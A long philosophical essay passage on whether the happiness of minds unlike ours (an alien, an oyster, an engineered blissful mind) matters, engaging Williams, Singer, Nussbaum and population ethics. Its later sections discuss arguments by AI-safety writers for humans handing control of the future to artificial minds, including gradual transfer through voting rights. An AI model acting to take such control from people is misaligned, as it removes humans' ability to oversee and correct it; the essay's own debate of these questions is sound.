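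It is easy to defend one of these claims and think you have defended another. A man who would save his own daughter before a stranger's needn't think that the stranger's daughter has a less valuable life. A woman who speaks only Welsh has to express all her opinions in Welsh, but they can be about any subject. Ben, who counted only 5 of the alien's 50 units because its mind is unlike his, needs the claim about value, which doesn't follow from loyalty or from the fact that he is human.

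### Likeness as evidence of feeling

We can't feel another person's toothache, but we can infer it because he has nerves like ours and winces as we do. The same inference works for some animals. In a discussion that appears both below the Effective Altruism Forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* and under the title *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?*, a reader argues that rats probably enjoy having the reward centres of their brains stimulated, because the chemistry resembles that of a happy human brain and the rats act as if they want more.

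Likeness to humans is much stronger evidence that a mind feels something than unlikeness is that it feels nothing. Someone who has only ever seen candles can conclude that a room is lit if she sees a candle burning in its window, but she can't conclude that a house without candles is dark, because it may have lamps. We know that nervous systems like ours can produce happiness, but we know very little about what else can.

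Likeness affects people's concern as well as their guesses about feelings. In "Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time", Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre (2019) asked about 3,500 people online to choose between photographs of very different living things. Some questions were about which creature's feelings the person could understand better, and others about which creature the person would save. The longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, the less empathy people reported, until the scores levelled off at a minimum. Compassion followed much the same pattern.

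These results fit two explanations. People may save the creatures they think have richer feelings, or they may favour those that look human and assume they feel more. Miralles and his colleagues suggest that human-like features trigger responses we normally have to other people. If so, people would judge an oyster less favourably because it has no face, even if it were happy.

Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis (2024) ran a similar test with artificial minds in "Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?" They asked 1,163 participants how wrong it would be to harm AI systems whose descriptions varied in 11 features. Every feature made harm seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from social qualities such as expressing emotion, recognising it in others, cooperating and making moral judgements.

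A human-like body is poor evidence of feeling, since a shop dummy has one. Expressions of emotion are better evidence in animals, but a designer can add them to a machine that feels nothing or leave them out of one that feels a great deal. The engineered mind is in ecstasy but might have no body and no way of expressing anything, so people who followed these cues would probably care very little about it.

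We can also see likeness that isn't there. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complains about science fiction in which aliens have strange bodies and human minds. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if it thinks like someone from an English-speaking country. We make this mistake about our alien if we decide that it must secretly be lonely after centuries without company.

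Someone who has no access to a creature's feelings is right to use its likeness to us as evidence of them, as long as she remembers that this evidence can be weak. But the happy being is happy by definition, so its unlikeness to us can't count as evidence that it isn't. Ben would need another reason to discount its happiness.

### Starting from human concerns

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2002 lecture published after his death. He began with the Renaissance, when nearly everyone assumed that humans had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some thought humans were splendid, and even Luther, who thought they were wretched, believed their wretchedness was a central concern of God's.

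Williams rejected the idea of importance in the scheme of things because he thought the universe had no point of view. He made the same objection to pessimists who feel that human life is absurd because we are so tiny. They think we fail a test of cosmic significance, but in his view there is no such test. He mentions Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about the vastness of space, and the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

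Like Korsgaard, Williams thought that things can be important only to someone. Humans are important to humans, and unsurprisingly our values give them a special place. He concluded that people who favour humans needn't claim that humans matter more "period". They may only be expressing the fact that humans matter more to us. In a summary quoted in University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused critics of this attitude of trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

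Up to this point, Williams's argument is compatible with caring a great deal about oysters. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the lecture, explains that we judge from a human point of view whether we conclude that humans matter more than other animals or that they don't. The fact that we can't avoid this point of view therefore doesn't determine which conclusion we should reach.

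Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against his critics and leads to a similar conclusion. According to Grau, Williams has no real argument against a person who simply values feeling and reason but not humanity as such. He can only tell her that her values have no firmer foundation than his. Anna could accept this and still count all 50 of the alien's units.

Julian Savulescu thinks Williams was wrong even about the foundation. He points out that one can believe pain is bad, and that its badness gives others a reason to relieve it, without believing in any cosmic order. Grau replies that Williams had argued elsewhere that nobody can have a reason to act that isn't connected to their own motives. He adds that if there were such reasons, some might be reasons to care about humanity. This is true, but Savulescu's basic point still seems right to me, because a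 toothache can be bad for the person who has it whether or not there is a cosmic order.

### An observer who feels everything

Williams also argued that the critics depend on an impossible point of view. Many utilitarians correct for bias by imagining an impartial observer, like Firth's, who is fully aware of everyone's suffering and cares about it equally. Williams thought that taking on every pain that any creature feels at a given moment would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He concluded that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of our sanity, not a prejudice.

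Peter Singer and Savulescu object that Williams's observer notices only suffering. A utilitarian observer would also take on every pleasure, and would want to destroy the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness. Singer thinks it would be extremely pessimistic to assume that it does.

Grau thinks that anything resembling a real person would be so tormented by the world's pain that sharing its pleasures too would be little consolation. He compares the case to one in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to torture one child to death if that would make all of humanity happy, and Alyosha says he wouldn't.

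Williams and Grau are probably right about what a human mind could bear. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain would be unable to operate. That is a reason for her not to try to feel it, but it doesn't show that some patients' pain matters less than others'. We can judge that two pains are equally bad without feeling either.

The objection is weaker still when we use the observer to judge the happy being. If a world contained only the oyster and the engineered mind, an observer who took on every feeling in it would experience mild warmth and ecstasy, with no suffering to drive it mad. Williams's argument gives us a reason to distrust the observer's reaction to our own world, where there is a great deal of suffering, but not its reaction to that one.

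### Loyalty to fellow humans

Williams begins his case for loyalty with the example of a fire. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, he says, we mobilise all the help we can because of that fact alone, without asking whether they can reason or plan. People accept "It's a human being" as a basic reason, without needing a further one.

Singer calls this attitude speciesism and compares it to racism and sexism. (Jaquet uses "speciesism" for any discrimination by species, which leaves open whether it is justified.) Williams thought the comparison failed. Few racists have thought that a person's race was enough of a reason by itself, so when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans usually treat being human as reason enough. They could mention language and culture, but it is hard to see why these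 should determine which beings we may eat.

Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could appeal to race alone. Grau answers that Williams was interested in how people actually think, and that he admitted favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference. The difference only shows how deep the attitude goes, and a deep attitude can still be wrong. We wouldn't think any better of a racist who stopped giving reasons beyond race itself.

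Savulescu also changes the example so that the people in the burning building are permanently unconscious. Many of us would then feel much less urgency, though those people are just as human. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) compare two rescues in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the mental capacities of a person. They think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is an ordinary conscious person, and they find it at least plausible that you may save the human.

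If they are right, loyalty can break a tie between two persons but can't outweigh the difference between a person and a being with no mind left. They suggest that the loyalty might rest on a shared history, because humans together developed the abilities that make them persons. They think it gives only weak reasons, which apply after we have met our stricter duties to persons of other species. They worry that even this limited loyalty may be prejudice.

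Cora Diamond has a different reason for thinking that the idea of a human being matters morally. In "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978), she observed that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good to eat. This can't be because the dead person might suffer. Diamond thought that customs like this help to form our idea of a human being, which we learn partly by sitting at a table where people eat but are never eaten.

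Grau uses Diamond's example against Savulescu, who argues that we care about persons and not about humans as such because we sometimes let people with severe brain damage die. Grau says that if our practices are evidence of what we value, we have to count burial as well as decisions about feeding tubes. He also quotes Jeff McMahan's reply to arguments of this kind, which is that when our practices conflict with a theory, the question is which of them is wrong. Still, I think Diamond is right that we can owe respect to a human body that no longer has any of a person's abilities. But a family's reverence for its grandmother's body isn't evidence about the happiness of other creatures, such as oysters.

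Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on genes or on who can breed with whom. He imagines that half of the people we know turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and says we would hardly mind. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still regard them as human. The ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics, and we apply it to those whose lives we recognise as like our own.

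This is a good answer, but it makes the limits of loyalty depend more on a shared way of life than on ancestry. Suppose a few of the aliens lived in a human town for a thousand years, paid their taxes and helped whenever the river flooded. Their neighbours might feel loyal to them long before they understood the sequences. The oyster could never join a community in this way.

McMahan, in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his years as Williams's student, accepts that relationships can give us special reasons to help. He has a much stronger reason to protect his own child than to protect a stranger. But he finds it absurd to think that his reason not to kill the child would become much weaker if she turned out to be a stranger's. Loyalty may justify doing more for our own side, but it doesn't justify harming others. He also thinks that belonging to the same species is one of the weakest ties,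 comparable to belonging to the same race.

How strongly people favour humans seems to depend partly on their upbringing. In "Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do", Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola, Guy Kahane and Paul Bloom (2021) asked 622 children and adults whether to save people or animals in danger. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. The children, aged five to nine, often chose several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Most would save ten pigs rather than one human.

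The children's answers suggest that people learn to strongly prefer humans, and that this preference isn't an unavoidable result of being human. This makes it harder to argue that starting from a human point of view leads to loyalty to humans. The answers don't show that adults are wrong, because the children may have been kind, or may not have understood what a human loses by dying.

### Visitors from space

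Williams thought our relations with other animals were peculiar in that the only question is how we should treat them. Animals can't argue with us or explain what they think of us. To see what would happen if someone could, he imagined intelligent visitors from space.

If the visitors want to kill us, Williams thought, the case is easy and we should defend ourselves. Robert Nozick had suggested that if we may eat animals because we are cleverer than they are, much cleverer aliens may eat us. Williams replied that if aliens proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. In a harder case, the visitors are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms. They want to live with us, rather closely, and make the world more disgusting by our standards.

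Williams then imagined visitors who are reasonable, benevolent and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is dangerous, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would presumably divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would appeal to people to stand up for humanity. Williams's main point is that we would understand this appeal at once, because loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have.

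Finally, Williams supposed that the wise visitors might decide that things here would never improve until humans were gone. People who think that morality consists of principles for all rational beings might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't just another human prejudice. Williams said the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

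Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would decide to remove us, but he thinks we should accept removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater misery. Savulescu says we could resist out of self-interest, which can give us reasons that compete with moral ones. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether universal morality could justify resistance.

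A morality without any special loyalty to humans can still justify resisting visitors who want to rewire our minds, if it includes more than adding up welfare. Mogensen's morality of respect covers rational agents of any species, so rewiring us without our consent would violate it even if we were happier afterwards. Singer can't use this argument so easily, because for a utilitarian, respecting people's choices matters only if it leads to better results.

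The same principle would entitle the alien to refuse if humans arrived on its planet, felt sorry for it and proposed to cure its indifference to love. Its neighbours could appeal to loyalty, as Williams's resisters do.

So Williams defends loyalty to one's own species, and other species could use the same defence. He doesn't claim that alien happiness is worthless or that it loses value as it becomes less like ours. His benevolent visitors may well be happier than we are, and someone could admit this while still resisting them. He also thought that we have good reason to extend our sympathy to other animals, and that humans are already disposed to do so. Ben can't cite him to support counting the alien's 50 units as 5.

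### Whether resemblance makes happiness valuable

*Morally valuable post-human futures?* makes the claim Ben needs. Its author, whom a reader calls Lila, writes that she values the experiences of animals and other beings insofar as they resemble human experience. She is responding to people who would welcome a universe full of computers running blissful minds. Such minds are roughly the engineered version of the happy being, on a very large scale.

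Lila starts from the difficulty of telling whether a strange mind is happy. A mind's reward function is the measure of success that it works to increase. If a high value of this function were enough for happiness, a "paperclipper", an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips, would be happy whenever it made them. An electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" would also be happy whenever it was set to "pleasure", but hardly anyone cares how such a switch is set. Lila concludes that satisfied reward functions aren't enough for value, and her best solution is to base her ethics on human experience.

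The example of the switch is convincing, but it doesn't support her solution. We are indifferent to the switch because we don't believe it feels anything. A reader similarly points out that a reward system is probably necessary for feeling but not sufficient. If we learned that the switch felt bliss in one position and agony in the other, most of us would want to know which position it was in. Likeness to humans matters in this example only as evidence of feeling, and we don't need that evidence once we know the switch feels.

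Lila resists this separation by suggesting that consciousness may just be similarity to one's own mind. She isn't confident about the idea, and admits that it would make people in a distant country less conscious than her fellow Americans, which she is very reluctant to accept. It would also mean that when two people differ, each is more conscious than the other by their own measure. That can't be true of consciousness, because whether a woman has a headache doesn't depend on who is judging.

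A more general problem with valuing experiences for being human is that envy, spite and boredom are as human as friendship. If likeness to human experience made an experience good, spiteful pleasure at a neighbour's bankruptcy would be worth more than an alien's innocent satisfaction with its sequence. People who value human experience don't think this. They think only some human experiences are worth having, so they must be judging them by something other than whether they are human.

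We might still use likeness only to adjust the value that an experience has for other reasons, as Ben does when he multiplies the alien's welfare by 0.1. If he also discounts suffering, his discount is as hard to defend as Kagan's was for two equal aches. If he discounts only happiness, he needs to explain why unfamiliar pleasures count for less while unfamiliar pains count in full.

A more modest attachment to human experience is easier to defend. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whom Pugh and colleagues discuss, thought it reasonable to cherish particular things because of their connection with us. A family might keep a battered dining table because of the conversations they have had around it, though a new one would be better in every way. Cohen said he wouldn't even want to remove all of humanity's bad features, such as envy, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we care about.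 This gives us a reason to hold on to human ways of feeling, but not to think that other beings' ways of feeling are worthless.

### Turning the rule round

A reader of Lila's post asks her to imagine a species that has never had love, friendship, humour or the pleasure of good food. If someone then invented one of these, the species would see no value in it, because it would be unlike anything they had felt. The reader is convinced that they would be wrong. We can set out the argument like this:

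1. If humans are right to value experiences only insofar as they resemble human ones, then any species is right to value experiences only insofar as they resemble its own.
2. A species without love that followed this rule would conclude that love is worthless.
3. That species would be mistaken about love.
4. No species is right to follow a rule that leads it into such a mistake, even when it knows all the other facts.
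5. Therefore, humans aren't right to value experiences only insofar as they resemble human ones.

Lila rejects the third premise. She is an anti-realist about value and says the loveless species would disagree with her values, but nobody could show that the species was objectively wrong. She doesn't think humour is valuable in itself either. It happens to be valuable to humans, and she would accept a world in which it wasn't.

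An anti-realist could instead reject the first premise. She might say that her rule is to value what resembles *human* experience, rather than whatever resembles the judge's own. Loveless aliens who valued only their own experiences would then be following a different rule. But they could hold their rule just as firmly, and if there is no further standard for judging the two rules, she can't say that hers is better.

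Other anti-realists would accept the third premise. On Gibbard's view, I can judge that the loveless aliens ought to value love, because I can plan to value it even in their situation. But if I criticise them for dismissing everything outside their own experience, I need to explain why I may do the same. I could make an exception for humans, but my only reason would be that I am human, and the aliens could give a reason of the same form for making an exception for themselves.

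The argument is harder to resist when it is about pain. The reader describes aliens who suffer as we do when someone cuts or hits them but feel no discomfort from burning or drowning. They would think a universe full of stabbings a terrible tragedy, but would see no reason to prevent humans from burning alive. The reader asks Lila whether she would also refuse to call a species mistaken if it failed to recognise that torturing humans is bad. A consistent anti-realist can refuse, as she would with Street's coherent Caligula, and still do everything she can to stop the burning. But most people would find it very hard to believe that these aliens had overlooked nothing.

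Anti-realism therefore lets Lila answer the argument, but it gives her no reason to adopt the rule. If no standard outside her applies to her values, she is as free to care about all happiness as about only the human kind. In her replies, she says that impartiality about values is a contradiction, since values always belong to someone. But Anna's concern for the alien is her own value, and it is still impartial between species.

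The argument doesn't show that every strange experience is valuable, or that the alien's satisfaction is worth as much as love. Someone can accept its conclusion and still prefer love, as long as familiarity isn't their only reason. Lila accepts that an experience could be better than ours by being a more intense version of something we know, like a purer heroin. She rejects the idea that a configuration of helium could be worth more than a human mind. But if the helium felt the same love for its children that she feels for hers, being made of helium would be an odd reason to care less about it.

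### Three Worlds Collide

In Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide*, three species judge one another, each by its own values. A human starship meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who eat most of their own children. The children are conscious and die in great pain. The Babyeaters regard this practice as the foundation of morality and are shocked to learn that humans don't share it. Then a far more powerful species arrives, which the humans call the Superhappies. The Superhappies have abolished pain among themselves and are horrified that human parents allow their children to suffer.

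The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat only children who weren't yet conscious, humans would give up pain and some of their unhappiness, and the Superhappies would take on a few of the others' values in return. In one ending, humanity accepts. In the other, members of the crew destroy a star system with billions of people still in it so that the Superhappies can't reach the rest of humanity.

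The Superhappies love one another intensely, so they aren't examples of the happy being. They are more like the benevolent managers in Williams's lecture. But the story separates loyalty from concern about suffering more sharply than he does. If the humans object to the Babyeaters because the children are in pain, they can't easily tell the Superhappies that human children's pain is nobody else's business. They can say that a grazed knee is much less bad than being eaten alive, and that some pain helps a child to grow up. These are arguments about how much the pain matters, and the Superhappies could consider them. But if the humans defend pain only as part of the human way of life, the Babyeaters can defend eating babies in the same way.

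A reader commenting on *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, a blog post about the story, recommends running back to Earth, marking the planet "here be dragons" on the map and letting nobody else go there. Williams considered a similar pact to leave each other alone, for visitors we couldn't live with. Leaving the Babyeaters alone is a poor solution because it would abandon their children, but it would be adequate for a contented alien that harms nobody, however little its life appeals to us.

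### Animals that are "so like us"

Likeness to humans often helps animals in practice, but in *Justice for Animals* (2023), Martha Nussbaum criticises treating it as the reason they matter. She calls this the "So Like Us" approach and associates it with the lawyer Steven Wise, who sought legal rights for chimpanzees and elephants largely because of their human-like abilities.

One of his organisation's clients was Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo who had the same name as Lee's imaginary mind. In 2005, she repeatedly touched a mark on her own head that she could see only in a mirror, which many scientists take as a sign of self-recognition. In 2022, New York's highest court ruled five to two that she wasn't entitled to the legal remedy that humans use to challenge unlawful imprisonment.

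Nussbaum supported Happy's case but not the idea that an elephant deserves protection because it resembles a human. She thinks that approach keeps the old ranking of nature, with humans at the top and other animals placed by how closely they resemble us. It gives little reason to protect animals for abilities we don't share, such as birds' ability to navigate by the Earth's magnetic field.

Her criticism is right about why Happy matters, but it does less to weaken the mirror test as evidence. If an elephant recognises herself in a mirror, that may be evidence of what she can suffer in captivity, so Happy's lawyers had good reason to mention it. They may also have had a tactical reason, since people's sympathy depends strongly on likeness. But it would be a mistake to conclude that an elephant who ignored the mirror had less of a claim not to be miserable.

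Nussbaum judges an animal's life by the norm for its species. That standard is hard to apply to the engineered mind, which belongs to no species. But we can reject human likeness as a measure of the mind's happiness without such a norm. If the mind feels ecstasy, that is a reason to think its life contains something good, whatever it is made of.

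## Whether to create such beings or give way to them

Parents of two happy children don't usually think they did anything wrong by not having a third, even if the third would have been just as happy. So a life can be good without anyone having a reason to start it. We might add happy beings to a world that otherwise stays the same, create them instead of new humans when there is room for only one or the other, or let them replace humans who are already alive. A reason to do the first may not be a reason to do the other two.

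### Adding, choosing and replacing

According to total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, no matter who has it. Suppose an island has room for a thousand minds, and that a human there would get 100 units of welfare a year and an engineered mind 10,000, as hedonism measures welfare. Together, the two theories imply that settling the island, if it is empty, with engineered minds is a hundred times as good as settling it with humans. If a thousand humans already live there and each has 40 years left, killing them painlessly would lose 4 million units, which the engineered minds that replaced them would make up in less than five months.

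Carlsmith points out that a utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, turn everybody's atoms into "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Real utilitarians oppose murder, and they can argue that killers misjudge the consequences and that people who expect to die are terrified. But if we stipulate that nobody on the island is afraid and that the calculation is correct, a utilitarian has to accept the killing. Mogensen's morality of respect gives a more direct objection, which is that the islanders have authority over their own lives and nobody asked for their consent.

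A pluralist about impersonal value thinks that love, knowledge and beauty make the world better, as pleasure does, so she can agree that engineered minds would improve an empty island. Whether she would prefer humans there depends on how much the other goods are worth. If a human year contains 100 units of pleasure and another 300 of love, knowledge and beauty, the engineered mind's 10,000 is still far more. To prefer humans, she must think that the other goods in a human year are worth more than 99 times as much as the pleasure in it, that they outrank pleasure in the way Kraut describes, or that pleasure is worth much less in a life that contains nothing else. If humans already live on the island, she can add that replacing them would destroy friendships and songs that exist now.

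Some philosophers deny that adding happy minds is good at all. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. David Benatar goes further in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), arguing that coming into existence harms anyone whose life will contain any pain. He thinks that pain is bad for whoever feels it, but that missing out on pleasure isn't bad for someone who never exists. The engineered mind would be a rare exception because it never feels pain. On Benatar's view, coming into existence would neither harm nor benefit it.

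Critical-level theories take a middle position. They hold that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. Suppose that level is 1,000 units over a lifetime. An oyster that gets 0.01 units a year for a thousand years gets 10 in total, so adding it makes the world worse by 990 units, even though its life is good for the oyster.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, explains how much the choice between these theories matters. If making vast numbers of barely happy minds produces the largest total, the world that total utilitarians like best might be actively bad according to critical-level theories. The best world according to critical-level theories might have only about 1 per cent of the value that total utilitarians think possible.

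### A mind that never gets bored

Much of the recent argument about these choices comes from writers on artificial intelligence, because some of them expect humans to face such choices soon. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive in detail from human morality.

Two of his examples are close to the engineered mind. One has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single highly optimised experience forever. The other has the feelings humans most enjoy, such as the feeling of having made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. A third example is the reverse of the happy being. It makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them.

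Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect one to appear by accident. He thinks the human wish for constant novelty is a quirk of our evolution, and that most possible machines with a goal would try alternatives for a while, then repeat the best one they had found forever. He adds that people who want a varied and surprising universe are themselves applying a human value. Anna could agree, since she never claimed that her concern for the alien came from any other source.

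His claim that losing one value can make the whole future worthless is more doubtful, and depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future scores 10 each for consciousness, pleasure and variety. If we add the scores, the total is 30, and removing variety lowers it to 20. If we multiply them, the total is 1,000, and removing variety lowers it to zero. The case of the unconscious discoverer is a good reason to multiply by consciousness, because without consciousness nobody is there to benefit. But it doesn't follow that we should also multiply by variety.

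The mind that replays its experience presumably enjoys it the first time. Repeating the experience can't remove the value of that first enjoyment, so at worst it adds nothing. It is doubtful that repetition adds nothing, though, since pain doesn't seem any less bad when it is repeated.

Yudkowsky may only mean that such a future is worth very little compared with what it could have been. That is more plausible, and such a future could still be very good. If the best possible future were worth a trillion times as much as all of human history so far, a future with a millionth of that value would still be worth a million human histories. People should care a great deal about the difference between the best future and the repetitive one, but they should still prefer the repetitive one to an empty universe if pleasure has any value by itself.

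### What a successor does with the world

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano separated two questions about an artificial mind: whether it has moral status, so that it could suffer in a way that matters, and whether we think it would be good if it got what it wanted. He thought the second matters much more for the long-run future. A contented mind that controls a galaxy and uses it to stack rocks has a good life, but the galaxy could have supported billions of others.

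Christiano was replying to people who feel we should be glad for artificial minds to inherit the world, whatever they do with it. He thought these people were comparing the minds to children, who will make their own strange art. In his view, it would be just as accurate to compare the minds to corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising its profits.

The happy being can easily have the first property without the second. The engineered mind wants nothing for anyone else, so if it came to own the world, it would leave it as it was or use it to prolong its own pleasure. The oyster couldn't run anything. The alien might fill a planet with long sequences of vibrations, and whether that would be a good use of the planet depends partly on how many contented aliens it takes to make the vibrations.

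Nate Soares, another researcher who worries about AI, says he would count it as a win if weird minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun in ways he struggled to understand. He hopes that our descendants will have values that astonish us, but he expects machines built with current methods to leave a wasteland. His 2022 ranking of possible futures includes a category called "Conscious Meh", for universes that contain a lot of experience and are at least as good as an empty one, but worse than one full of lives like those of fairly happy people today. He would presumably put a universe of engineered minds there. A hedonist would put it near the top, so the two could disagree about its value even if they agreed on everything those minds felt.

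The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that total utilitarians have little reason to care whether artificial minds share human preferences. On their view, the satisfaction a civilisation of conscious machines gets from making paperclips counts as much as anyone else's. Humans also take pleasure in things that look arbitrary from outside, such as owning a luxury wristwatch. Barnett doubts that humans would fill the universe with happy minds if they stayed in charge, because few people are total utilitarians, and when humans breed conscious animals in large numbers, it is usually for food.

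Christiano replies to the first point that a civilisation produces far more of what it aims at than of anything it produces by accident. If the paperclip-makers spend 99 per cent of their resources on wire and 1 per cent on themselves, a civilisation that aimed at happiness could support up to a hundred times as many happy minds. This is a good answer as long as someone else would aim at happiness. Barnett's second point is that humans mostly wouldn't. If he is right, we are comparing two civilisations that each produce happiness as a side effect. How humans treat chickens supports his view, though people might behave better once they were much richer and had longer to think.

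Barnett thinks human extinction would be very bad, mainly because everyone alive would die. He objects to valuing the species itself in addition to the people in it. Someone who did so might accept a hundred-year delay in curing ageing, during which billions of people would die, to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

Even someone who agreed with Barnett would have a reason to hesitate before giving way to happy beings. The engineered mind could never decide to hand the world back, so humans can keep the choice open only by staying in charge. Bentham's Bulldog wants people to eventually hand most important decisions to artificial minds, but only to ones that are interested in moral questions, have made good decisions when less was at stake and will change their values when they meet a better argument. A mind that only feels pleasure meets none of these requirements, though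 a wise successor might still choose to create such minds.

### Stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humans should one day make way for artificial creatures with better lives. He starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. For example, it is wrong to damage the climate for profit, even though the people who suffer from it might not have existed otherwise.

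Shiller then argues that we can't easily accept this principle and reject its counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. One policy might lead to a population with 50 units of welfare each, and another to an entirely different population with 100 each. If we choose the first, nobody is worse off, because the people it creates wouldn't exist under the second. If the choice is still wrong, it must be because it leads to less well-being, and then we also seem to have a reason to choose more well-being whenever we can.

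If artificial creatures could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources, the second principle implies that our successors should be artificial. Shiller rules out doing this by force or asking anyone to commit suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that this would be good and decent, but not that we would have a duty to do it.

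His successors are very different from the happy being. He assumes that they could fall in love, write novels and appreciate the beauty of a theorem, and that they would be kinder and wiser than we are. Some may object that a good life needs struggle, but he replies that designers could give them struggles too, even gambling problems or a run of failed romances. For those who value diversity, he says that artificial minds could differ from each other more than humans do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

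These replies don't help with the engineered mind. It can't have a failed romance, and a million copies of it would be about as uniform as a population can be. Shiller's principle supports replacing humans with engineered minds only if those minds have much better lives than ours, and someone who thinks love and knowledge contribute a great deal to well-being will deny that they do.

The last humans would also lose more. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler imagined that humanity became infertile, so that everyone alive could finish a normal life but nobody would come after them. He thought many people would lose interest in what they were doing, because the value of a medical discovery or a tradition depends partly on whether later people can use it or carry it on. Shiller's creatures could finish the research and sing the songs, but engineered minds would do neither. Humans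 who gave way to them would lose some of the point of their work, which makes it harder to say that their loss is comparatively small.

Some of the loss would remain even with the successors Shiller proposes, since many people want human grandchildren. He compares attachment to our species with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. But a woman's wish for human grandchildren, like the loyalty Williams defended, needn't involve thinking that other lives are less valuable. She can count it as part of what she would lose by giving way, without being biased.

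### Living with minds that want other things

Humans might also live alongside these happy beings. Carlsmith separates two fears about machines that love paperclips. One is that the machines will kill people and take their property. The other is that the machines' values will shape the future, so that it contains little of what we care about. Ordinary morality clearly condemns the killing and stealing, but its implications for the second fear are much less clear.

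To show this, he imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their spare money on boxes of paperclips, which fill their garages and sometimes their living rooms. In a liberal society, what people do with their own property is mostly their business, even though the neighbours may find it absurd. Carlsmith calls wishes about how other people should use what is properly theirs "meddling preferences".

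We can give someone's wishes weight without sharing them. A man who finds his neighbour's collection ridiculous can still help her carry it in from the rain. Carlsmith thinks we should treat agents with other values this way. We shouldn't kill or enslave them, and we should help them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so. He doesn't think we should simply satisfy as many preferences as possible, partly because some people are sadists, and he agrees that nobody may torture a child, even in the privacy of their own home.

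Carlsmith also considers a man who wakes up among peaceful aliens who spend everything on paperclips, never suffer and are hardly ever happy. Even if he had the power to turn their factories over to something more fun, he should probably leave most of them alone. The happy alien has an even better claim to be left alone, since interfering with it would also destroy a good deal of happiness. By the same principle, the alien may not take over our planet to make room for longer sequences.

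This case for tolerance concerns agents that already exist. It isn't a reason to create more of them, because a being that doesn't exist has no property and no wishes. If the wishes of merely possible beings counted, a designer could make the reason for creating a being as strong as he liked by planning one that would want very badly to have been born.

But once we have made such beings, we have to share the world with them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if artificial minds had political rights, they would eventually make almost all decisions, because there would be so many of them. He sees this as one of the better ways for humans to hand over control. Creating minds can therefore gradually turn into giving way to them. If a thousand islanders welcomed nine thousand aliens and gave each a vote, the islanders would be left with a tenth of the votes without anyone breaking a rule. This problem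 doesn't arise with the oyster or the engineered mind, because neither would use a vote.

### Contentment by design

Someone who makes a mind also decides what it will want, and could choose wants that suit him. In "Against Willing Servitude" (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing artificial minds with moral status to be our willing servants would violate their autonomy. Steve Petersen had defended the opposite view in "Designing People to Serve" (2012), arguing that it could be permissible to design people whose nature makes them want to do tasks the rest of us find unpleasant.

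Someone might build a robot that loves cleaning and happily scrubs floors all day. The maker could say in his defence that he didn't override any earlier wishes, because the robot had none. Nobody chooses their basic desires, and humans got their taste for sugar from evolution. But evolution has no aims, whereas the maker designed the robot's desires so that whatever it decided would benefit him. If the robot can think about its life, this looks a lot like manipulation. It would look less like manipulation if the maker had built the robot so that it could grow tired of cleaning and leave.

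Bales's objection applies only to minds with some autonomy to violate. It would apply to a company that designed the alien to love arranging vibrations and then sold the results, but not to the makers of an oyster or an engineered mind.

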